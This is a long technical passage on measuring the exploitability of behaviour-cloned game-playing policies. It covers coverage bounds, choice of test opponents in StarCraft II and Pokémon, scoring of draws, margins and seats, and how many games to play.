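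The coefficient above depends on the clone, which doesn't exist until after training. Best responses to the experts are fixed in advance, but using them instead can hide poor coverage. In the three-state game, a best response to the expert stays out of the contested state, so coverage looks fine, while a best response to the clone goes straight in. The later paper by Freihaut and colleagues therefore takes the largest coefficient over all policies, C_max, and proves that any method using only recordings needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² samples to reduce the Nash gap to ε (here a target, not the imitation error). Behaviour cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε². No method limited to recordings can improve on cloning's dependence on ε, so a developer who has only recordings can't expect a new algorithm to fix the problem.

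C_max is hard to calculate. The same paper gives its exact value for the three-state game but describes the calculation as challenging even for a small grid.

### When a good copy is safe

Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is zero when the experts visit every state and the clone matches their state-action frequencies exactly. This holds because the probability of an action in a given state is the frequency of the state-action pair divided by the frequency of the state, so a clone that matches the frequencies also matches the experts' policy in every state they visit.

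Clones can match how often the experts visit each state and still be exploitable. In another of the team's examples, two players share a reward and lose a point whenever their actions differ. The clones visit all three states exactly as often as the experts but choose mismatched actions, and the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ).

Full coverage gives only a weak guarantee when the copy is imperfect. Tang and colleagues bound the damage by a multiple of ε u H/β and show that this bound is essentially tight. Here ε is the imitation error, u is the most the experts can lose from a single deviation, H is the length of the game and β is the frequency of the rarest state. Since the frequencies add up to 1, 1/β is at least the number of states, which in Go is something like 10¹⁷⁰.

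Bergerault and colleagues have a more encouraging result for experts with dominant strategies. A strategy is dominant if it is a best response to anything the other players do. In that case,

NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

and no coverage term appears. An opponent facing the clones can do no better than play the expert strategy, so it has no reason to seek out strange situations. Even here the copy has to be very good. With two players and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40,000ε, which is below the trivial limit of 200 only if ε is under 0.005.

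Competitive games seldom meet the condition. Rock-paper-scissors and poker, for example, have no dominant strategy because the best reply depends on the opponent. The team extends the bound to such games by adding a term, δ(ε), to its numerator of 2nε. The term measures how much a best response can change, in the situations the experts visit, when the clones are off by ε. If a slight error in the clones can flip the best response completely, δ(ε) is 2 and the bound is useless.

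### Experiments on a small grid and in Tic-Tac-Toe

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, tested whether a clone can fill in the missing situations by generalising from similar ones. Their first game is a race on a 3 by 3 grid. Two players move left, right, up or down, and a player who bumps into a wall or the other player stays put. The first to reach the top right corner scores +1 and the other −1. The players can't share a square, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. They start at equal distances from the goal, and the game value is zero. (The paper gives the distance as five steps, but no square on this grid is more than four from a corner.)

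The team computed several equilibria, mixed them to produce the expert, and trained clones on data sets of 10 to 500 samples. The clones differed in how they represented a position:

| Representation | Size | What it encodes | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 288 features | A separate entry for every state and action | Stayed high |
| Relational | 80 features | Directions to the opponent and goal, whether either is adjacent, and whether the player is at the goal or in a corner | Stayed high |
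| Deep linear network | 262 parameters | Learned from the raw positions | Fell to zero |

The tabular and relational clones fitted the training data perfectly but were still exploitable, so no one could have detected this weakness from their imitation accuracy.

The theory predicts the tabular failure. A table treats every state as unrelated to every other, so it contains nothing about states missing from the data. The relational result is more surprising, because the team designed those features to carry over between similar positions. They explain it with a version of the concentrability coefficient that compares features instead of states. This version depends on whether an opponent can produce combinations of features that the recordings barely cover. If two positions have similar features, what the clone learns in one can help in the other, so this coefficient can be finite when the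 ordinary one is infinite.

If every position has the same features, the coefficient takes its minimum value of 1, but the clone can't tell positions apart or represent the expert's policy. Good features have to preserve only the relevant differences between positions. The team didn't calculate the coefficients for the grid. They inferred that the coefficient was small for the network because the network succeeded, and large for the others because they failed. So the experiment shows that representation can decide whether a clone is exploitable, but it doesn't give developers a way to know in advance which representation will work.

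In Tic-Tac-Toe, learning a representation with a convolutional network did not reduce the Nash gap. The network was trained on games between perfect players, computed by exhaustive search over the game's 765 positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Perfect players always draw against each other, so their games leave out the positions that follow a losing move, and an opponent may well profit by making such a move against the network.

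The team instead had an exploring player reach unfamiliar positions, asked the expert what to do there, and cloned the answers. This lowered the Nash gap, and the method also beat plain cloning in Connect Four. These results support the view that positions missing from the training data caused the failure, since both methods end with ordinary behaviour cloning and differ mainly in which positions they train on. But the method needs an expert that can be queried about new positions, such as a perfect solver, so it can't be used with only a collection of old human games.

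### When the average is the better measure

The worst score isn't the right measure for every purpose. If a developer knows which opponents the clone will play and in what proportions, and those opponents won't adapt, the mean score weighted by those proportions is the clone's expected result, whereas the worst score doesn't account for how often each opponent appears.

Suppose policy A scores +0.4 against 99% of its opponents and −0.8 against the remaining 1%, while policy B scores +0.1 against everyone. A's mean score is 0.388 and its worst is −0.8, while B's mean and worst are both 0.1. On a server where players are matched at random and don't study the program, A is clearly the better choice. Its worst score comes from an opponent it meets once in a hundred games, or never meets if that opponent exists only in the tester's laboratory.

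Tang and colleagues accept a similar point about the value gap. Their running example is an app that recommends routes to drivers. If the drivers follow the recommendations, it is reasonable to ask only whether they do as well as before. The Nash gap becomes relevant when drivers start looking for better routes of their own.

Many real populations lie somewhere between. If a fraction q of opponents pick whichever listed strategy hurts the policy most, and the rest play as before, the expected score is

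(1 − q) × mean + q × worst score

For policy A this is 0.388 − 1.188q, which stays above B's 0.1 until q reaches about 24%. A developer who expects fewer adaptive opponents than that should still prefer A. But q may rise, because once one player discovers how to beat a frozen policy, others can copy the method and the policy can't respond. When money is at stake, as in online poker, opponents also have a reason to search for weaknesses. Testers can publish the score against each opponent along with the minimum, so that readers can apply weights based on their own expectations.

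## Choosing the opponents to test against

The choice of opponents can affect which of two policies appears safer. For example, compare the paper-heavy policy from earlier sections with a rock-heavy policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Paper-heavy policy | Rock-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rock | +1/3 | 0 |
| Constant paper | +1/3 | −1/4 |
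| Constant scissors | −2/3 | +1/4 |
| **Worst score, rock and paper only** | +1/3 | −1/4 |
| **Worst score, all three** | −2/3 | −1/4 |

The paper-heavy policy ranks higher when the only test opponents are one that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. Adding an opponent that always plays scissors reverses the ranking. The second ranking is correct because the list now contains every pure strategy. In a large game, nobody can list them all, so adding one more opponent might reverse the ranking again.

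Suppose policy A has a higher worst score than policy B over a set S. Adding an opponent τ puts A behind exactly when

v(A, τ) < min( WS(S, B), v(B, τ) )

That is, the new opponent has to beat A more heavily than any opponent, old or new, beats B. An opponent that plays much like those already in S is unlikely to do that, so the variety of opponents matters more than how many there are.

### Duplicates and weak opponents

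Both policies have a mean score of 0 over the three opponents in the table. If the tester lists rock twice, the means become +1/12 for the paper-heavy policy and 0 for the rock-heavy one. If the tester lists scissors twice instead, they become −1/6 and +1/16. The tester can therefore decide which policy has the higher mean by choosing which opponent to duplicate. The worst scores stay at −2/3 for the paper-heavy policy and −1/4 for the rock-heavy one.

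*Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls a rating method clone-invariant if repeating a strategy doesn't affect the ratings of the others. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo can lack this property, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports the same of an extension of Elo that represents cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to fix the problem. It scores each agent against an equilibrium mixture of the whole pool, in which copies of an agent share the weight that the original alone would have had. They concede that the method takes control away from the user, because the pool determines which opponents count.

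A minimum is clone-invariant without any such machinery, because adding a copy of an opponent doesn't change the lowest score. It is also more extreme than Nash averaging, since it puts all the weight on one opponent and chooses that opponent separately for each policy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that invariance to copies of tasks leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important. The same objection applies to opponents, since a tester who is especially worried about one opponent can't make it count more by listing it twice.

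Near-duplicates are almost as harmless. If a policy's expected score against a new opponent is within 0.02 of its expected score against a listed one, adding the new opponent can lower the worst score by at most 0.02. This bound applies to true expected scores. In a real test, each additional opponent is another chance for bad luck to produce a low average.

Weak opponents raise a policy's mean score but seldom produce its lowest one. An opponent that is weak overall can still do so, however, if it exploits a particular flaw in the policy. A player that always plays rock loses every round to one that always plays paper, but it is the best response to one that always plays scissors. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues used include one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Keeping such players in the set takes little more than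 computing time.

### Where the opponents come from

The demonstrators are an obvious choice, and Lei and colleagues use them. Testing against them shows whether the clone can compete with the players it copied. The demonstrators must still be available to play, which is easy to arrange if they are programs. An archive of games from a public server supplies training data but no opponents, unless the tester trains more clones to stand in for the human players.

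The main problem with using demonstrators as opponents is that the clone was trained on their games, so a match against one of them will tend to stay in situations that the data cover, where a clone plays best. The demonstrators also chose their strategies before the clone existed, so none of them chose a strategy to attack it. For example, a perfect clone of the paper-heavy player breaks even with its only demonstrator but loses heavily to constant scissors.

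Demonstrators can still exploit a clone trained on their play. For example, a clone trained equally on a constant-paper player and a constant-scissors player does worst against the scissors player. A low score against a demonstrator is therefore much more informative about exploitability than a high one.

Developers address the familiarity problem by testing the clone against held-out demonstrators, players whose games they left out of the training data entirely. They have to divide the data by player, because a clone trained on some of each player's games still learns everyone's habits.

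It isn't clear how much harder this makes the test. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 randomly chosen programs and kept the other 13 out of training, repeating the experiment with ten different splits. When one training program played another, the network predicted 69.1% of moves correctly. When a training program played an unseen opponent, which resembles a clone facing a held-out player, accuracy on the training program's moves was 67.4%. Accuracy on the unseen programs' own moves was lower, at 56–58%. Accuracy is a poor guide to exploitability, as the previous section explained, but the small drop against unseen opponents suggests that held-out players from the same community may not take a clone far from the positions it was trained on.

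Checkpoints are copies of a policy saved during training. They require no extra training and range from weak to strong, but they usually share an architecture, a data set and many tendencies in play. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, found that progress against such similar opponents can be misleading. Their system, Metamon, plays competitive Pokémon, a two-player battle game with hidden information. They had one of its policies play recent checkpoints of itself, then trained it further on those games. The new policy did much better against its predecessor but improved inconsistently against human players. From the recorded battles, the team concluded that it was playing as though every opponent were its predecessor.

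Scripted players follow hand-written rules. They take little compute and are reproducible, and a programmer can write one to test a suspected weakness. For instance, a Pokémon can use each of its moves only a limited number of times per battle, and Metamon's inputs leave out how many uses remain. Grigsby and colleagues report that the most noticeable flaw of their final policies is losing to opponents who drag out the battle until the moves run out, and that self-play lacked opponents who force such endings. A scripted player that only stalls would be worth adding to the opponent set, even if it lost to most other players.

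A tester comparing several policies can also play them against one another, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do with language models. This round robin needs no outside opponents, but each policy faces a different set of opponents unless it also plays a copy of itself. With three policies, A faces B and C while B faces A and C, so the strongest policy gets the easiest set. Including the copies gives every policy the same opponents, but in a symmetric game it also caps every worst score at zero.

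Policies trained on the same recordings may share a weakness that none of them exploits. Choosing opponents that play well doesn't solve this. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that once models play close to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, none can outperform another and their results become indistinguishable. Its example is Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their troops among several battlefields.

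None of these opponents has trained against the particular clone under test, which is the job of a purpose-built exploiter.

### The reference agents of AlphaStar Unplugged

Developers can also publish a set of trained policies for everyone to test against, as Mathieu and colleagues did for StarCraft II in 2023. They considered testing against a wide panel of human players, including professionals, which would be the most informative test but also the hardest to arrange. As a compromise, they chose seven fixed opponents: the strongest built-in bot that plays within the rules, and six reference agents trained only on recorded human games.

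Three of the six agents rely on behaviour cloning. One is a plain clone, and another is the same clone after further training on wins by top players. The third, MuZero Supervised, is trained to predict the winner as well as the recorded action. The other three use recorded results to improve on cloning. Two of them use actor-critic training, which shifts a policy towards actions that a second network, the critic, gives a higher estimated chance of winning. The last adds a search through possible continuations while it plays.

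The team combined the results into an Elo rating and a robustness score. The paper defines robustness as one minus the minimum win rate against the reference agents, but its results table can't be using that formula. An agent that won every game would get 0%, yet the table gives 100% to the full AlphaStar, by far the strongest agent, and 3% to the built-in bot. The reported figures seem to be the minimum win rate itself, so robustness is an agent's win rate against the reference agent it does worst against, from 0 to 100%.

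The table below adds a column that isn't in the paper, the win rate that Elo predicts for each agent against the top-rated one.

| Agent | Elo | Elo's prediction against the top agent | Robustness | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1578 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Emphatic actor-critic | 1563 | 48% | 43% | 97% |
| Actor-critic | 1548 | 46% | 43% | 98% |
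| Fine-tuned clone | 1485 | 37% | 36% | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised | 1425 | 29% | 30% | 92% |
| Plain clone | 1380 | 24% | 25% | 88% |

The bot never comes close to setting the minimum. The top agents also rank differently against it. The plain actor-critic agent does best, and the agent with the highest robustness only ties for third. The team used the bot to tune settings and discard unpromising experiments, which is another reason not to rely on it for a final score.

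Robustness follows Elo closely. The predictions are within about a percentage point for the three cloning-based agents and within five for the rest, and the agents' order is the same. The minimum therefore adds little here to a single ranking. According to the paper, StarCraft II has plenty of cycles, so the likely explanation is that the reference agents are too alike. All six share an architecture and a data set, and all build on behaviour cloning.

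The top agent's 50% is what it would score against the copy of itself in the set. If that copy is its worst opponent, the agent scores at least 50% against every other opponent in the set, but it could still be easy to exploit. The full AlphaStar, which is not in the set, won essentially every game against each of the six.

Adding AlphaStar would therefore cut all six figures to about zero. This would bound each agent's exploitability far better, but testers could no longer tell the agents apart. A tester who wants to rank policies needs some opponents that at least a few of the policies can resist, and could report the score with and without an overwhelming opponent. Mathieu and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which a policy wins every game. Its Elo rating then has no finite value, and they recommend expanding the set of opponents.

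The paper also averages over StarCraft's three races, which differ in their units and buildings, before taking the minimum. A real opponent could always choose the race that the policy handles worst. Counting each opponent once per race would turn seven opponents into 21 without training anything new. Each opponent's existing figure is an average over its races, so the new minimum could only be lower or the same.

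### Opponent pools for Pokémon

Grigsby and colleagues began with a dozen scripted opponents for Metamon but settled on six because they found it hard to get meaningful diversity from so many. One picks moves at random, and another imitates opponents from the original games. Two choose attacks mainly for damage, and one of these also considers health. The fifth comes from a software library, and the sixth comes from a fan-made version of the game that its creator intended to be as difficult as possible.

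The team averaged each policy's win rate over these six to get a composite score. This suits its purpose of measuring basic knowledge of the game during development, but including the random player can only raise the average. The policies eventually saturated the benchmark in the main format. Such opponents were far weaker than experienced humans. The software library's player, for example, won 16 of 75 battles against people in the first-generation version of that format.

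The team then tested against very different opponents, including its own clones, a search program called Foul Play, an agent built on a language model, and human players on the public server. The best Metamon policy reached the top 10% of active players, but the team noticed that its agents sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies.

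An opponent in Pokémon is thus a policy together with a team. The researchers tested with about 1,000 deliberately varied teams per format, a collection of teams that approximate the choices of top players, and 10 to 20 sample teams per format from expert forums. If a tester draws teams at random and reports one win rate per policy, the average can hide a single disastrous team, just as it can hide a bad race in StarCraft. Measuring a separate win rate for every team would take too many games, but the tester could group teams by style of play.

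*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with a broader pool of opponents. Entrants played one another and a large set of baselines run by the organisers. According to the competition's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, scripted players filled the bottom of the ladder, and Metamon policies with known ratings on the public server linked the results to human play. The pool also included agents based on language models.

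One Metamon model appeared under two usernames, once with a small set of human teams and once choosing from about 20,000. Averaging over opponents counts this network twice. Taking the minimum avoids that problem, and the second entry may help because an unusual team can expose a weakness that the standard ones don't.

The organisers kept several of the strongest baselines private until the competition ended, so entrants could meet them only on the ladder. Many entrants finished just above the best public baseline, well apart from the few that could compete with the private ones. Many may have started from the public baselines and improved them a little, since teams that had extended those baselines took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournament. The clustering is therefore not clear evidence that entrants tuned their agents to beat the best public baseline. Entrants could still practise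 against the private baselines, because they could create unlimited usernames, and they played about 75,000 battles before qualifying began. A stricter test would keep some opponents off the ladder until the entries were final.

The main PokéAgent ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, as Elo does, but fits all the battles together. The paper also shows head-to-head records for the top entrants, with blanks where a pair played too few games. These records show an entrant's worst listed result, but not its worst score against a common set of opponents. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which covers a different Pokémon tournament format, does include tools for measuring exploitability.

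### Keeping the set fixed

It is hard to give every policy the same opponents on a live leaderboard. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports results for 39 language models across ten games. In 293 cases, two models never met in a particular game because one was retired first. A model that misses its most dangerous opponent this way gets a higher worst score without being any harder to exploit. The paper's skill profiles, which are not worst scores, also depend on which models are present. The paper rescales each skill for display to run from 0 to 1 across the current pool, so a model's position can change when another model joins.

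Testers who want to compare policies over several years should therefore prefer opponents whose code and weights they can store. They also need to keep settings such as the time limit constant. In the PokéAgent competition, agents based on language models often switched to simpler fallback methods when short of time, or lost because they ran out of it. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a longer timer, on which the same agent may be considerably stronger.

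The tester can add opponents to a fixed set later. Each earlier policy that someone can still run then needs to play only the new opponent. The tester can publish the expanded set under a new version number alongside the old scores, so that policies nobody can rerun remain comparable on the old version.

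## Scoring each game: wins, losses, draws and margins

After choosing the opponents, the tester needs a formula that turns game results into a score. The choice between two reasonable formulas can change which opponent counts as worst for a policy, as well as the scale of the published number.

### The win-loss score

For Pong and Connect Four, Lei and colleagues use

score = (wins − losses) / games

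This win-loss score is the average result when a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Without draws, every game that isn't a win is a loss, so a win rate of w gives a score of 2w − 1. Solving for w gives

w = (1 + score) / 2

The team's plain clone had a worst score of −0.832 in Pong. With no draws, this means it won 8.4% of its games against its toughest opponent and lost 91.6%, not 83.2%.

When some games end in draws, (1 + score)/2 equals the win rate plus half the draw rate. A win-loss score of −0.832 could mean anything from 8.4% wins with no draws to 16.8% draws with no wins. Counting a draw as half a win therefore just rescales the win-loss score to run from 0 to 1, so the worst opponent is the same under either measure.

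*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) counts a draw as half a win. Its program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, which the paper reports as an "effective win rate" of 85%. The win-loss score is +0.70, and the plain win rate, which gives no credit for draws, is 75%.

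### Draws

The plain win rate can pick a different worst opponent. Suppose a policy plays 100 games against each of two opponents, C and D.

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Plain win rate | Draws as half | Win-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40% | −0.20 |
| D | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 52.5% | +0.05 |

The policy's win rate is lowest against D, although D beat it only five times, but its win-loss score is lowest against C, which beat it 60 times.

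The scores disagree because they value draws differently. If a draw is worth a fraction x of a win, the policy earns 0.40 per game against C and 0.10 + 0.85x against D, so D is the worse opponent for the policy when x is below about 0.35. The plain win rate sets x to 0, and the win-loss score sets it to 1/2. Football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw set x to 1/3, which would make D slightly worse, since the policy would earn 115 points per 100 games against D and 120 against C.

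For measuring exploitability, a draw should count as 1/2 because this keeps the game zero-sum. With any other value, the two players' scores don't add up to a constant, and an even match has no fixed score. The plain win rate can be badly misleading in checkers, where perfect play leads to a draw, according to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020). A perfect checkers program never beats another perfect program, so its worst plain win rate is 0%, the same as for a program that loses every game to some opponent. The perfect program's worst win-loss score is 0, while the other program's is −1.

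Plain win rates also change with the draw rate, even when the two sides' relative strength changes little. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had the chess program Stockfish play against itself at three reduced strengths. From the weakest setting to the strongest, White's win rate in games with a forced first move fell from 51.0% to 42.4%, while draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. White's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, fell only from 53.4% to 51.8%. The team estimated it from these games and a second set with forced replies by Black.

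When the team repeated the weakest setting on another computer with rewritten software, draws rose from 1.1% to 18.8% and White's win rate fell to 43.0%. A difference in plain win rates between two machines may therefore mostly reflect a difference in draw rates.

Some testers leave draws out altogether. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) shows that this amounts to replaying each drawn game until somebody wins. If the policy wins with probability p and draws with probability d, its chance of eventually winning is

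p + dp + d²p + … = p / (1 − d)

According to the paper, many draws between two players suggest that they are similar in strength, and this formula discards that evidence. A record of 15 wins and 4 losses gives 79% with either no draws or 81 draws, while the win-loss score is +0.58 with no draws and +0.11 with 81. Dropping draws is especially risky for a worst score, because an opponent who draws 98 games and wins 2 would give the policy 0%, the lowest possible figure, and would displace C as the worst opponent.

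Unfinished games raise the same problem. Flick and colleagues stopped games after 300 half-moves in their earlier studies and counted them as draws. In the repeat study, this cutoff produced 88 of the 334 draws. In their later studies they raised the limit to 400 and excluded unfinished games, which made little difference because only 15 of the 22,620 games were unfinished. Excluding them could matter a lot for a policy that stalls when it is losing, because this would leave out many of its likely defeats. The tester should set the limit and decide how to treat unfinished games before the test, and keep both the same for every opponent.

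The win-loss score also doesn't show how often a policy loses. A policy that draws all 2,000 games against an opponent scores 0, and so does one that wins 1,000 and loses 1,000, but the first is much safer when a single defeat would do serious harm. The two records also differ in variance, which affects how many games a test needs. Publishing the numbers of wins, draws and losses against each opponent takes little space and lets readers apply whichever formula they prefer.

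### Margins

In poker and some other games, the size of a win matters. Suppose a policy plays two opponents, X and Y, for chips.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win-loss score | Average chips per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40%, by 1 chip each | 60%, by 1 chip each | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Y | 55%, by 1 chip each | 45%, by 4 chips each | +0.10 | 0.55 − 1.80 = −1.25 |

The policy loses more than six times as many chips per game to Y as to X. The win-loss score doesn't measure the size of defeats, so it makes X the worst opponent and suggests that the policy beats Y.

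Real poker players produce records like the one against Y. Siler (2010), in *Social and Psychological Challenges of Poker*, analysed about 27 million online hands and found that players who won a larger share of their hands tended to make less money. The relationship was strongest at small stakes, where players had more trouble weighing frequent small gains against occasional large losses. A clone trained on such players' hands could well reproduce the pattern, and a win-loss score would then make it look safer than it is.

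The result also depends on what counts as one game. Suppose the tester groups the games into matches of 100 and awards each match to whoever is ahead in chips at the end. If the games are independent, the policy wins fewer than 2% of its matches against X and draws about 1%, for a win-loss score of about −0.96. Against Y, the policy needs more than 80 wins out of 100 to finish ahead, which almost never happens, so the policy's score is practically −1. Y is now the worst opponent under the win-loss score as well. Long matches make the win-loss score reflect the size of defeats, but they also push both scores towards −1, which makes the two opponents hard to tell apart.

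The best guide to choosing a score is what the players are trying to maximise. In poker that is usually chips, and good players fold many weak hands to keep their losses small. If single hands are scored only as wins or losses, each fold counts as badly as losing every chip. In Go, a player who is ahead may give up points to make the win safer, so scoring by average margin would penalise sensible play. The worst score bounds exploitability only in the payoff the tester chooses, so a worst score in wins and losses doesn't limit how many chips an opponent could take.

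Average margins also don't show how losses are spread across games. A policy that loses 1 chip in every game has the same average as one that breaks even in 99 games out of 100 and loses 100 chips in the other. The second policy probably has one serious flaw that its developer could look for, whereas the first is weak more generally. Measuring the second policy's average accurately takes far more games.

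### Chips and big blinds

A chip has no fixed value, so poker researchers usually measure winnings in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, usually twice the small blind. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) use thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is a single hand. Others use big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/g (*PokerSkill*, 2026).

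The big blind is 100 chips in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models at poker, and 2 chips in the tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran. Losing one chip per hand is therefore a loss of 1 big blind per 100 hands (1 bb/100) in the first and 50 bb/100 in the second. Players also start each hand with 200 big blinds in the first and 100 in the second, so even after conversion to bb/100, a single mistake can lose twice as much in the first.

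A policy that always folds is a useful reference point. Against an opponent who always raises, it loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, for an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, or 75 bb/100. Any policy that loses more than this in its worst case would do better to fold every hand.

The unit of a published score isn't always clear. Lei and colleagues describe their poker score as the average difference between chips won and lost, but they cite the software toolkit RLCard for the game. *RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019) defines poker rewards as big blinds won per hand, so the published scores could be in chips or big blinds.

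### Seats

The first player can force a win in Connect Four by starting in the centre, as Böck confirmed by computer in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025). Against the best defence, the win comes with the 41st of 42 discs, so the first player has to play accurately for almost the whole game.

Weaker players often fail to win with this advantage. When Flick and colleagues had the weakest bot on their platform play itself at Connect Four, the first player won 63.1% of games when it opened in the centre column but only 32% to 45% when it opened in another column. How much moving first helps therefore depends on who is playing, so a tester can't correct an unbalanced test by subtracting a standard amount.

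An unbalanced test can name the wrong opponent. Suppose a Connect Four clone has these win-loss scores:

| Opponent | Clone moves first | Clone moves second | Half the games in each seat | Unbalanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.10 | +0.14 (clone first in 70% of games) |
| F | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.10 | −0.14 (clone first in 30% of games) |

E is the more dangerous opponent in both seats, but the unbalanced test makes F look more dangerous. The error disappears if the clone plays each opponent equally often from each seat.

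The advantage is smaller in poker but still large enough to matter. Bowling and colleagues computed Cepheus, a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em. They proved that when both players play perfectly, the dealer, who acts last in the later rounds of betting, wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g on average. A near-perfect policy that was the dealer in 60% of its hands would win about 18 mbb/g against a copy of itself. In balanced matches, Cepheus beat a strong 2011 program by only 8 mbb/g, so making that program the dealer in 60% of hands would probably have reversed the result.

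Testers can instead report each seat separately and compare it with that seat's game value. A limit hold'em policy with a worst score of +50 mbb/g as the dealer appears to be winning, but its exploitability in that seat is at least 87.7 − 50 = 37.7 mbb/g. In the other seat, where the value is about −89 mbb/g, a worst score of −50 looks like a loss but gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. This comparison works well when a game has a known value that real policies can approach. It doesn't help in Connect Four's second seat, where every policy has an exploitability of zero, so balancing the seats is more informative for that game.

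The simplest way to balance the seats is to swap them after every game, as *PokerSkill* does after every hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues play every shuffled sequence of 100 hands twice, exchanging the seats and the cards the second time. Each player then gets the same cards in the same seats as its opponent did, which also removes some of the luck. Bowling's team used a similar format, known as duplicate poker.

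Some games have roles that can't be swapped so easily. In the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, one landlord plays against two cooperating peasants. Zha and colleagues compare two learning programs, NFSP and DQN, and report the results for each role separately. NFSP won 70% of games as the landlord and 73% as the peasants, so its overall lead didn't come from having the easier role.

### Different games

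Averaging worst scores across several games gives an overall figure that depends on arbitrary units. Suppose two imitation methods each produce one clone for Pong and one for poker. The first method's clones have worst scores of −0.8 in Pong and −1.0 big blinds per hand in poker, and the second's have −0.2 and −1.4. The averages are −0.9 and −0.8, so the second method looks safer. If the tester measures the same clones' poker results in small blinds instead, the poker scores double, the averages become −1.4 and −1.5, and the first method looks safer.

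The same comparison of NFSP and DQN reports results in units with different scales. NFSP scores 9.56 in no-limit hold'em and −0.03 in limit hold'em, both in big blinds per hand, where 0 is an even result. Its score of 0.70 as the Dou Dizhu landlord is a win rate, where 0.5 is an even result. Averaging all seven rows of the results gives 1.71, and about 80% of that comes from no-limit hold'em. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) uses another unit for Mahjong, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, so four equal players would average 1.5 each.

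Dividing by the largest possible loss puts every game on a scale from −1 to +1, but it doesn't make scores comparable across games. With 200 big blinds at stake, the policy that always folds, which loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, would score −0.75/200, or about −0.004, which looks nearly perfect.

Even the same win-loss score can reflect different gaps in skill in different games. Sokota and colleagues point out that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in games like chess, because good Stratego play involves a lot of randomness. A score of −0.5 against a top player would therefore suggest a larger gap in skill in Stratego than in chess. A tester with several games can report the worst score for each game separately and compare policies one game at a time.

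## Deciding how many games to play

A tester estimates the worst score by averaging scores over a finite number of games against each opponent and taking the lowest average. Luck affects every average, and the lowest tends to come from an opponent against whom the policy was unlucky. Playing fewer games therefore tends to make a published worst score lower as well as less precise. The examples below mostly use 2,000 games per opponent, as Lei and colleagues did in their AAAI paper, or 500, as they did in *ELA*. The examples also use eight opponents, the number of demonstrators in the team's Pong data.

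### The error of one average

Let w and l be the probabilities that the policy wins and loses a game, so its expected win-loss score is s = w − l. The square of a single result is 1 for a win or a loss and 0 for a draw, so the expected square is w + l. Subtracting the square of the expected score gives the variance of one game:

variance = w + l − s²

The average score over n independent games has a standard error of √(variance / n), and about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score. In an even match without draws, w and l are both 1/2 and s is 0, so the variance is 1, the largest possible value. The 95% margin is then 1.96/√500, or about 0.088, for 500 games, and halving it to about 0.044 takes four times as many games, or 2,000.

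Lopsided matches and matches with many draws are less noisy. A score of −0.832 without draws has a variance of 1 − 0.692 = 0.308 and a margin of 0.024 at 2,000 games. If the same score came from 16.8% draws and no wins, the variance would be 0.140 and the margin 0.016. A tester who doesn't know the result in advance can plan for a variance of 1.

The formula assumes that the games are independent. An opponent that learns from earlier games breaks this assumption unless the tester resets the opponent's memory before each game. If the game has no chance events and both players always choose their most probable move, every game with the same seating is identical, so one game in each seat gives the exact expected score. The tester should decide beforehand whether the clone draws its moves at random from its probabilities or always plays the most probable one, because these are different policies.

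### Why the lowest average is too low

Suppose the clone's expected score is 0 against each of eight opponents, there are no draws, and the tester reports the lowest of the eight average scores. If the errors are approximately normal, the reported score is expected to fall 1.42 standard errors below the true score. This is a bias of −0.032 at 2,000 games per opponent and −0.064 at 500.

| Equally hard opponents | Bias at 2,000 games each | Bias at 500 games each |
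|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.013 | −0.025 |
| 4 | −0.023 | −0.046 |
| 8 | −0.032 | −0.064 |
| 20 | −0.042 | −0.084 |
| 50 | −0.050 | −0.101 |

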